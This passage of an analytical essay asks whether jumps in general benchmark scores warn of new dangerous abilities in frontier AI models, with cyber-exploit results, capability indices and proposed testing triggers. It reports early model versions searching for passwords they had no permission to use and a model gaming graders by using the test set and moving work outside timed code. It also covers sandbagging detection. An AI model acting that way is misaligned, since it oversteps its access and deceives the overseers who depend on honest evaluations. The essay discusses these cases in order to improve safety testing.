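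The jump in hacking results was larger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In the paper's other tests, Opus 4.6 almost never developed an exploit by itself. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits a step change and gives it as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access to the model.

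AISI found a large but less abrupt improvement. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level hacking tasks. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems. AISI points out that its ranges have no active defenders.

Epoch AI combined such results into a cyber index, using the same basic method as its general index. The cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight line fitted to progress since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Much of the difference came from unsaturated tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.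 Both tests appeared after Mythos Preview, so nobody could have calculated the full seven-month lead when Anthropic announced the model.

The evidence for a jump in finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also offering up to $100 million in credits for defensive work with Mythos Preview, and a large increase in searching will turn up more flaws even if the tool is no better. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined, got one minor vulnerability and four false positives from Mythos Preview. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding flaws.

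Exploit development and the completed network attack both count as new dangerous abilities by the definition above. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for them, and that they followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is good evidence for the correlation claim but weaker evidence about unrelated skills, because writing exploits is a kind of programming, and Anthropic trains its models heavily to program.

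### How much warning the jump gave

The general jump and the hacking ability were in the same model, so the general scores could only have come before the ability's discovery, not before the ability itself. The index played no known part in that discovery. Anthropic introduced the AECI in the same document that announced the model. Earlier, it had a general impression, formed during training, that the model would be very strong.

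That impression led to the 24-hour review in February, which checked whether the model might damage Anthropic's own systems, not whether customers could use it for attacks. The review also missed a good deal of the risk. Anthropic says that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff, and that some of them later took reckless actions, such as searching for passwords they had no permission to use.

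The main hacking tests seem to have begun a week or two after internal use started on 24 February, since Carlini and colleagues, writing in April, describe their findings as the work of the past month. If the general impression of the model prompted these tests, it gave Anthropic perhaps an extra month before the announcement. But a company that tests every leading model for hacking would have found the same thing without that impression.

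People who tracked hacking directly had better warning before Mythos Preview was announced. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. Opus 4.6 had also completed 28 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones in its best attempt.

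In *Claude Mythos #3* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who argues that progress was mostly continuous. Scores on Cybench, for instance, rose from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and any steady improvement looks sudden if one counts only tasks above some level of difficulty. Mowshowitz partly agrees, but thinks that the underlying ability also rose unusually fast, and that the timing probably surprised even people at Anthropic. Both views can be true, since a person following the hacking benchmarks should have expected this ability fairly soon, though not necessarily in April.

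#### Was it a jump for the industry?

The five-month figure compares Mythos Preview only with other Anthropic models. The May 2026 Substack post *How good is Mythos?* uses Anthropic's published benchmark results to estimate the model's score on Epoch AI's public index. It estimates a score of about 160.4, which is one month ahead of the industry-wide trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raises the estimate to two months ahead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* also reports outside estimates that put the model on trend, and suggests that Anthropic may simply have caught up after lagging on this index.

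Mythos Preview's lead of one or two months over the trend may be overstated, because the post dates it by its announcement and other models by their general release, and some developers announce results months before customers can use the model. The improvement was uneven. Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and little more than one month ahead on a test of hard academic questions, and it matched the trend on a test of using a computer. That is closer to a jump in coding with some general improvement than to an equal gain on everything.

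Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's would be the better guide to hacking because its tests resemble hacking more closely, which undermines the idea that unrelated benchmarks can give warning. Anthropic also names only a handful of the benchmarks in its index. If the index includes hacking tests, using it to forecast hacking ability is partly circular.

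Measured against the industry as a whole, Mythos Preview was one or two months ahead in general capability and seven months ahead in exploit development. The intervals overlap, so the true gap between those figures could be small. If the estimates are right, the general score would not have predicted most of the jump in exploit development.

#### What the early checkpoint showed

Outside testers received at least two versions of Mythos Preview, an early checkpoint (a copy saved before training ended) and the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. This caused much of the confusion over how good the model was. *How good is Mythos?* found it less than one month ahead on hacking tests and about level with GPT-5.5, but testers had not yet published results for the stronger version.

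The early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, against 3 for Mythos Preview, and did better on a range of smaller hacking tasks. The later checkpoint was stronger in AISI's tests, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck, but the later checkpoint was also well ahead in Epoch AI's wider collection of tests.

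So a developer who tests an early checkpoint can get a real warning and still underestimate the final model. The early version could already do something no released model had done, which was reason enough to prepare, but a forecast of its final strength would have been too low. This is a reason to repeat the hacking tests on later checkpoints, and it has little to do with general scores.

GPT-5.5 also shows that the jump was a poor guide to other companies' progress. According to Axios, Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking skills, but GPT-5.5 came close within a month. A forecaster waiting for a joint jump from OpenAI would have seen nothing unusual, because the strongest version of GPT-5.5 was not clearly ahead of the company's trend on Epoch AI's general index. The level of the index would have been a better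 guide, since GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and the estimates for Mythos Preview are between 160 and 162.

### Models that came after

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. It scored about 1 point above Anthropic's old trend line, well within the error, and Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) describes it as almost exactly on the line. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, was also on trend, and Anthropic (2026) found that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Neither model introduced a dangerous capability that was new to the industry. Both are true negatives, which are easily forgotten but must be included in any fair count.

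If the Mythos jump had come from all of Anthropic's work suddenly becoming twice as productive, Opus 4.7 should probably have benefited too, though it may have been released too soon to show this. Mowshowitz attributes the jump to size, because Anthropic had learned how to train a larger model usefully. Todd notes that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which fits this explanation. If size was the cause, people inside Anthropic could have predicted much of the jump from it, and the benchmark scores would have added less to what they already knew. Anthropic attributes the gains to advances by its human researchers but keeps the details secret.

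Joint benchmark gains may have failed to forecast the new capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 in June. Its general score was only modestly above Mythos Preview's, yet Anthropic reported "significant capability gains" across its chemistry and biology tests. In one exercise on plant disease, teams of biologists without specialist training who used the model outperformed teams of specialists overall. Graders estimated that two days of work by a two-person team was worth 40 to 95 ordinary working days. Anthropic judged the model to be close to its threshold for helping to create novel chemical and biological weapons, but not over it, mainly because the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement.

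Mythos Preview's jump had brought no comparable change in biology. Anthropic judged in April that the model's biological risk profile was effectively similar to that of earlier models. One could therefore call the jump a false alarm for biology and the June gains a miss. One could also count the two together as a hit with a two-month lead, since the biological gains followed in the successor. Both descriptions fit the facts, and a forecaster who had not named a danger and a deadline in April could claim success either way.

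Claude Opus 5, which followed later in the summer, gives cleaner evidence. It was the first model in the Opus series to score above the old trend, at 162.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from 161.3 for Mythos 5. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. Here is how often Anthropic's models developed a complete exploit on ExploitBench, with about 410 attempts each:

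| Model | Position on Anthropic's index | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On the old trend | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Above it, at 162.1 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Above it, at 161.3 | 132 |

A model that rose above the trend therefore gained most of an ability its predecessor barely had, without training aimed at that ability. This is about the strongest evidence there is for the correlation claim. But other models in the industry already had the ability, and it appeared at the same time as the general gain, not after it. The table also gives more support for forecasting from a model's score than from a jump in its score. Anyone who knew that a model scoring 161 could write exploits had good reason to test the next model that scored 162, whether or not its score had jumped.

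The last Anthropic model in this series, Claude Mythos 5.1, scored 161.98, about as far above the old trend line as the other Mythos models, and crossed no new threshold in biology or automated research. Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump had raised the trend line once without speeding up later progress. In an October assessment that drew on unreleased models, METR instead estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so Anthropic's conclusion may not have held for long.

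OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved another first success by solving the Zero Energy range. The company's pretraining loss had been falling unusually fast since February. It is much less clear whether its general benchmark scores also jumped, since METR found no comparable acceleration in Epoch AI's index. The fall in loss may have forecast this success when benchmark scores did not, but there isn't enough evidence to tell.

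### Specialised systems

All the cases so far concern general-purpose language models. AI systems that work only with molecules, proteins or genomes can't answer exam questions or fix programs, so they have no scores on general benchmarks, and their improvements can't show up as joint jumps.

In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that a drug-discovery model had generated about 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including known chemical weapons. The scientists did not make any of the molecules. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that a model trained on genomes had designed complete viruses. They built and tested about 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. These viruses infect only bacteria, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data.

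Neither system could have caused a disaster by itself. On CSIS's ladder they supply designs, and an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and a lot of skill. But computer models had not previously designed whole working viruses, and the general indices of September 2025 contained nothing that could have forecast this. These are clear misses in biology, where a miss could be especially harmful.

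General models are now catching up with some of this work. Anthropic asks its models to predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell will assemble properly, and compares their predictions with those of ESM-2, a specialised protein model from 2022. It found that every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards beat simple use of ESM-2. When Anthropic also gave the models training data that could mislead them, most did worse, but Mythos 5 did not.

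This suggests one way general scores might matter even for specialised tools. If a general model can operate a tool that only experts could use before, and can notice bad data, the tool becomes useful to more people. The danger would then depend on both systems, and a developer who watched only its own model's scores would miss what the other system contributes.

### The cases together

The table puts all the episodes side by side. "Own trend" means a jump relative to the same company's earlier models.

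| Episode | Joint jump | New dangerous ability | Order | Lead time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Probably | None found | False alarm | None | Weak: no index or trend existed |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Probably | Exploiting known flaws | Same model | Zero; published 13 months later | Moderate for the ability, weak for the jump |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Yes | Expert-level hacking; possible help with biological weapons | Jump first | 7 to 10 months | Good for the jump, weak for the link |
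| GPT-4.5, 2025 | Own trend only | None found | Correct silence, or a false alarm on its own trend | None | Moderate |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Own trend; doubtful for the industry | Exploit development; first complete network attack | Same model | Zero; perhaps a month before announcement | Strong for the ability, moderate for the jump |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, spring 2026 | No | None new to the industry | Correct silence | None | Good |
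| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Little further gain | Biology near a threshold | Possible miss, or a delayed hit | Zero or 2 months | Weak |
| Claude Opus 5, summer 2026 | Own trend only | None new to the industry | Exploit skill rose in the same model | Zero | Good for the correlation |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Unclear | Solved a much harder network range | Unclear | Unknown | Weak |
| Specialised biological and chemical models, 2022–2025 | No | Toxic molecules; working viruses that infect bacteria | Miss | None | Good that they were missed, weaker on how dangerous they are |

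Counting Mythos Preview generously, there were four joint jumps, and a new danger appeared with or after three of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%, even if the cases were independent draws. They aren't independent or random, because people remember the jumps associated with new dangers.

The one-year deadline makes the record look better than it is. New dangers arrived in April 2025, May 2025 and April 2026, so an alarm raised on any date between April 2024 and April 2026 would have proved correct within a year. With a three-month deadline, the reasoning models count as a false alarm instead of a hit. They are also the only clear case in which the jump came before the danger, so the evidence for a useful lead time depends on one episode and a favourable choice of deadline.

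The cases support a weaker claim, that a model well above its developer's earlier models may have dangerous abilities those models lacked. Mythos Preview and Opus 5 are examples. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 are also consistent with the claim, since they had neither the jump nor the new abilities. This pattern justifies testing a model that jumps promptly for hacking and other dangers, but it isn't enough to predict which danger will appear or when. A model that stays on trend, as GPT-5.5 more or less did, still needs the tests.

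## Using joint improvement in safety frameworks

Developers already use general scores to decide which models to test and to argue that a particular danger has not arrived. OpenAI has also proposed using loss to set levels that no company should pass without better safeguards. How reliable a score needs to be depends on its use. A score that is good enough to prompt a round of tests may be far too unreliable to justify skipping them.

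### Scores that start the tests

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy that developers well behind the leaders can adapt. It lets them skip intensive tests for dangerous abilities while their models stay below set scores on general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and on less intensive tests related to weapons, hacking and AI research. The models must also have had no special training on chemical or biological data. METR leaves the scores blank but suggests setting the general ones safely below those of the best models of early 2024.

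This rule doesn't require joint improvement, because reaching the set score on any one benchmark is enough to start the tests. It also depends on the level of the score, regardless of how slowly the model reached it. This fits past cases, in which score levels have been a better guide than jumps.

After the first full round of tests, METR's draft requires new ones whenever a model is trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last model tested, and at least every six months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. The six-month rule catches gradual gains from better tools and later training, which may never appear as a jump.

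Leading developers can't rely on being behind their competitors, so they compare each model with the last one they tested. The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers even minor updates if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Anthropic must publish a new discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, and it judged that Mythos Preview met this standard. The standard is very open to argument because it doesn't specify an index or a number of points.

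The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer do less testing if a new model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher on the relevant quick benchmarks. This is a safer inference than concluding that a model poses no new danger because its scores didn't jump, since a model that stays on trend is still better than its predecessor.

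### Ruling out an AI-driven acceleration

In April 2026 Anthropic used its index to address the danger of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, which no single test measures well. Its framework has a threshold for AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Because the worry is this feedback loop, only the part of a speedup that AI causes counts toward the threshold.

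The company had previously relied on a set of research tasks, such as making a model train faster, because a model that failed them was unlikely to be near the threshold. But Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, exceeded the top human performance levels on all of them, so the company could no longer use them to rule out that a model was near the threshold. The index could replace them, because if AI were doubling the pace of progress, general capabilities should be rising faster than before. A steady trend would therefore be evidence against such a doubling.

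A steady trend doesn't rule out that AI is speeding up research, because something else could be slowing progress at the same time. Suppose that good ideas were getting harder to find, and that progress without AI would have fallen to 60% of its earlier pace. If AI then doubled that pace, the trend would steepen by only 20%, which noise in the index could easily hide. A steady trend is still reassuring, because a feedback loop is less worrying if it is too weak to overcome other obstacles. But this evidence arrives late, since the index can reflect AI's effect on research only after the resulting models exist.

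In the event, the trend had steepened, so the measure ruled nothing out. Anthropic then gave four arguments for why the rise didn't show AI doubling the pace:

1. The company could trace the gains to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had given no significant help.
2. The slope reflects the work of the models used to build Mythos Preview, while the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview itself will contribute.
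3. Staff who answered a survey reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but productivity on tasks doesn't turn into progress at the same rate, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas.
4. Early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself shrank when the company looked into them. Some turned out to be reliable execution of an approach that a human had specified.

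The first argument is the most direct, but outsiders are least able to check it because Anthropic kept the details secret, though it told external reviewers more. The fourth argument has a bias, which Anthropic acknowledges. The company followed up on claims of large contributions, which could only lower the estimates, and probably didn't look as hard for contributions that people had overlooked.

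The second argument seems weak to me­thodical critics for a simple reason.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that if weaker AI systems had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up even more. So if AI had caused the bend, that would be a reason to worry more about Mythos Preview, not less.

### The dispute over productivity

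Redwood's main criticism concerns the third argument. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research gets a far lower figure from the labour-and-compute formula that Tadepalli also used. If everyone at a company works $X$ times faster while the compute for experiments stays fixed, software progress speeds up by $X^{0.55}$. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, so the overall speedup is

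$$\tfrac{2}{3}X^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

With $X = 4$ this comes to about 1.75, which is already close to Anthropic's threshold of 2. Redwood considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the choice makes a large difference:

| Exponent on labour | Overall speedup if staff work 4 times faster | Staff speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
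| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

Crossing the threshold would take a fortyfold gain only if the exponent were about 0.25, just outside this range. At the other end of the range, a true fourfold gain would already have crossed it.

But Redwood doubts that the survey measured $X$. An engineer might say that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of that work was worth doing only because AI made it quick. Redwood guesses that AI was about as valuable as having staff work 1.55 times faster, which by the same formula speeds up progress by only about 18%. Redwood and Anthropic therefore agree that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, but they disagree about how much more productivity it would take to get there, which matters for the next model.

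Anthropic based its conclusion mostly on daily experience of using the model, and less on the index or the survey. In that use, the model didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Later releases added less evidence than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't change the slope ratio, because the calculation only counts models that beat the company's previous best. By the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was treating the April jump as a single step up, but METR's October estimate soon cast doubt on that conclusion.

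An index can't establish causes, so Anthropic has started to publish more direct measures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This share is much closer to what the threshold describes than a rise in benchmark scores is.

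### Loss as a limit

Setting a limit requires a better measure than triggering extra tests, because a mistaken limit can hold back a harmless model while a dangerous one goes ahead, whereas a mistaken trigger only wastes some testing time. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the idea, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

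A fixed compute limit becomes looser every year, because better algorithms let developers build stronger models with the same compute. A loss limit doesn't have this problem. But Don't Worry About the Vase notes that losses are hard to compare between companies, so a single limit couldn't apply to all of them without a shared test.

*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises three objections from Kaplan. Two are that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, as GPT-4.5 and o3 showed, and that a developer could adjust its training to make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Customers wouldn't notice because they never see the loss, but they do see finished benchmark scores, so developers have a commercial reason not to make those look bad.

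The third objection is that if companies can't lower their loss any further, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to act against people's intentions. A badly designed task can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and, according to 凤凰网, evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

 

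The gain from GPT-4o to o3 shows how much developers could improve models by moving effort into reinforcement learning, which a limit based on loss alone could miss. The best reply is that Pachocki never proposed using loss alone. If a limit applied as soon as either the loss or the finished model's general score reached a set level, developers could not avoid it by moving effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan would also track how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

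General scores have their own weakness as limits because they are imprecise. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 is more than six points wide. If the limit were 162, a developer could argue that the model was under it and a critic could argue that it was over, and the interval would be consistent with both claims.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another worry from Anthropic, that companies could find better ways to train models while they wait for the limit to rise. They would then apply all these improvements at once, and the next model's capabilities could jump by an unusually large amount. Closely spaced limits, with full tests at each one, would reduce this problem. The Frontier Model Forum similarly observes that developers who raise capabilities in small, planned steps tend to encounter fewer surprises.

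### What a warning is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of releases bring a new dangerous ability, and that the warning signal catches 60% of these and also goes off for 15% of the others. Out of 1,000 releases, the results would be:

| | New dangerous ability | No new dangerous ability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| **Silence** | 40 | 765 | 805 |

A warning raises the chance of a new danger from 10% to about 31% (60/195), and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 5% (40/805). Nobody knows the real rates, because the record of past jumps is far too short to estimate them. If the signal went off for 30% of harmless releases instead of 15%, a warning would raise the chance to only 18%.

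Is 31% high enough to act on? That depends on the cost of acting. If a response costs $c$ and would prevent a harm of size $H$, it is worth taking when the chance of the danger exceeds $c/H$. Here are some invented costs, with the harm set at 100:

| Response | Cost | Worth taking above | After a warning (31%) | After silence (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard direct tests | 1 | 1% | Yes | Yes |
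| Earlier and wider tests | 12 | 12% | Yes | No |
| Short delay to release | 25 | 25% | Yes | No |
| Cancelling the release | 60 | 60% | No | No |

Different estimates of the effort of testing and the harm of a catastrophe would change the cutoffs, but direct tests take so little effort relative to that harm that a 5% chance of a dangerous capability easily justifies them. A lack of joint improvement is therefore no reason to skip them.

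Adding a direct test makes this clearer. Suppose it detects 80% of new dangerous abilities and wrongly flags 5% of harmless models:

| General score | Direct test | Chance of a new dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Positive | 88% |
| Warning | Negative | 9% |
| Silence | Positive | 46% |
| Silence | Negative | 1% |

If a clean test follows a warning, the chance that the model has the dangerous ability is 9%, almost what it was before the warning, so the developer should test again with different methods. A positive test without a warning is more alarming than a warning alone. Testing only after warnings would miss 52 of the 100 dangerous abilities, compared with 20 if the developer ran direct tests on every model.

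These figures are based on the assumption that the general score and the direct test fail independently, which is probably too optimistic. If an ability is unusual enough not to affect general benchmark scores, the testers may not have thought to test for it either.

### A workable procedure

A developer should choose the benchmarks before it knows how the new model scores. They should cover different skills but exclude tests of hacking and weapons knowledge, or the index will partly measure the dangerous capabilities it is supposed to forecast. The Frontier Model Forum recommends writing down methods in advance for some assessments, but warns that testers often find flaws only after they start. The developer should therefore be able to change the benchmarks, as long as it announces the changes and reports the scores under both the old and new sets. METR's draft calls for approval two weeks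 before any change to the policy takes effect, and for a public log.

Some of the benchmarks should be kept private, preferably by an outside group. If a model gains 15 points on the public tests and 3 on the private ones, its developer has probably trained for the public tests, intentionally or not.

During training, a developer can track loss on several kinds of text, including scientific and technical text, before most benchmarks are informative, then run the benchmarks on checkpoints once reinforcement learning is under way. Some developers have begun building dashboards that show these indicators in real time. But the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was weaker than the later one, so an early result that raises no concern shouldn't be treated as final.

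The trigger has to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether it had been met. One version would require the bottom of the model's 80% interval to be above the score expected from its developer's trend, and the model to do better than predicted in at least two thirds of the skill groups. The second condition prevents a very high coding score alone from counting as a joint jump. A separate trigger should apply whenever a model scores higher than any model that has been fully tested, even if the improvement was gradual.

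The developer can estimate the rate of false alarms by applying the rule to past releases, using only the data available at the time. Anthropic did something similar for Mythos Preview by refitting its index at each earlier release date to check whether each new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out. This check is worthwhile because the method of Ho and colleagues often raised false alarms in simulations.

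Each trigger needs an action, a deadline and a person responsible. For example, if benchmark scores jump together during training, the developer could limit access to the model to essential staff within a day, start testing directly for dangerous capabilities within a week, and hold the release until a named executive has reviewed the results. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests stronger security for the rest of the training run if the tests confirm a danger. The people who run the tests should be separate from those who build the model and from those who decide whether to release it.

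Finally, the developer should record every release, including those that set off no alarm, and state in advance how long it will wait before calling an alarm false. Six months would be reasonable. Without this record, people will remember Mythos Preview and forget Opus 4.7. Outsiders should be able to check the record, and Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Confidentiality can make such checks difficult. In METR's October assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, but METR could disclose when its findings depended on what was missing.

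### Ways the signal can fail

Once an index has consequences, people have reasons to manipulate it. A company that wants publicity may train for the benchmarks and set off false alarms, while one that wants to avoid a delay may try to keep its scores down. Models can also inflate their scores without anyone intending it. In one of Anthropic's research tasks, Mythos Preview found the grader's test set and trained its forecasting model on that data. In another, it moved the real work outside the part of the program the grader timed. Anthropic checked the transcripts and excluded such attempts, and any developer that relies on an index would need to do the same.

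Saturation, which made Mythos Preview's score so uncertain, is harder to fix because someone has to keep producing harder tests. The problem has persisted. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A sensible rule would treat the index as missing when too few benchmarks can still separate the top models. The developer would then have to run the wider tests by default, because the index would give no warning whatever the model could do.

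Narrow abilities also don't always rise and fall with the general score. Mythos Preview's general score had jumped, but it did worse than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. METR's draft sends specialised biological and chemical models, which general indices miss, straight to the fuller tests. Other frameworks could copy this precaution, which takes little effort.

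Finally, a model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. General scores can help detect this in a way that direct tests alone can't. If a model does as well as expected in mathematics, coding and science but far worse than expected at hacking, the gap is suspicious. Pimpale and colleagues could predict ordinary benchmark scores to within about 7 points, so a hacking score 25 points below its prediction is unlikely to be normal prediction error. Refusals or a faulty test setup could produce the same gap, and the developer should rule these out by testing a version that doesn't refuse and reading the transcripts. The Frontier Model Forum also advises that unexpectedly low results may call for more thorough testing.

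A model that held back on every test would be harder to catch this way, because its scores would all fall together, leaving no gap. Comparing the scores with the model's loss would help, because a developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning, when the model has had less training that could teach it to hide what it can do. If a model had much lower loss than its predecessor but no better scores, the developer would need to explain why before releasing it.
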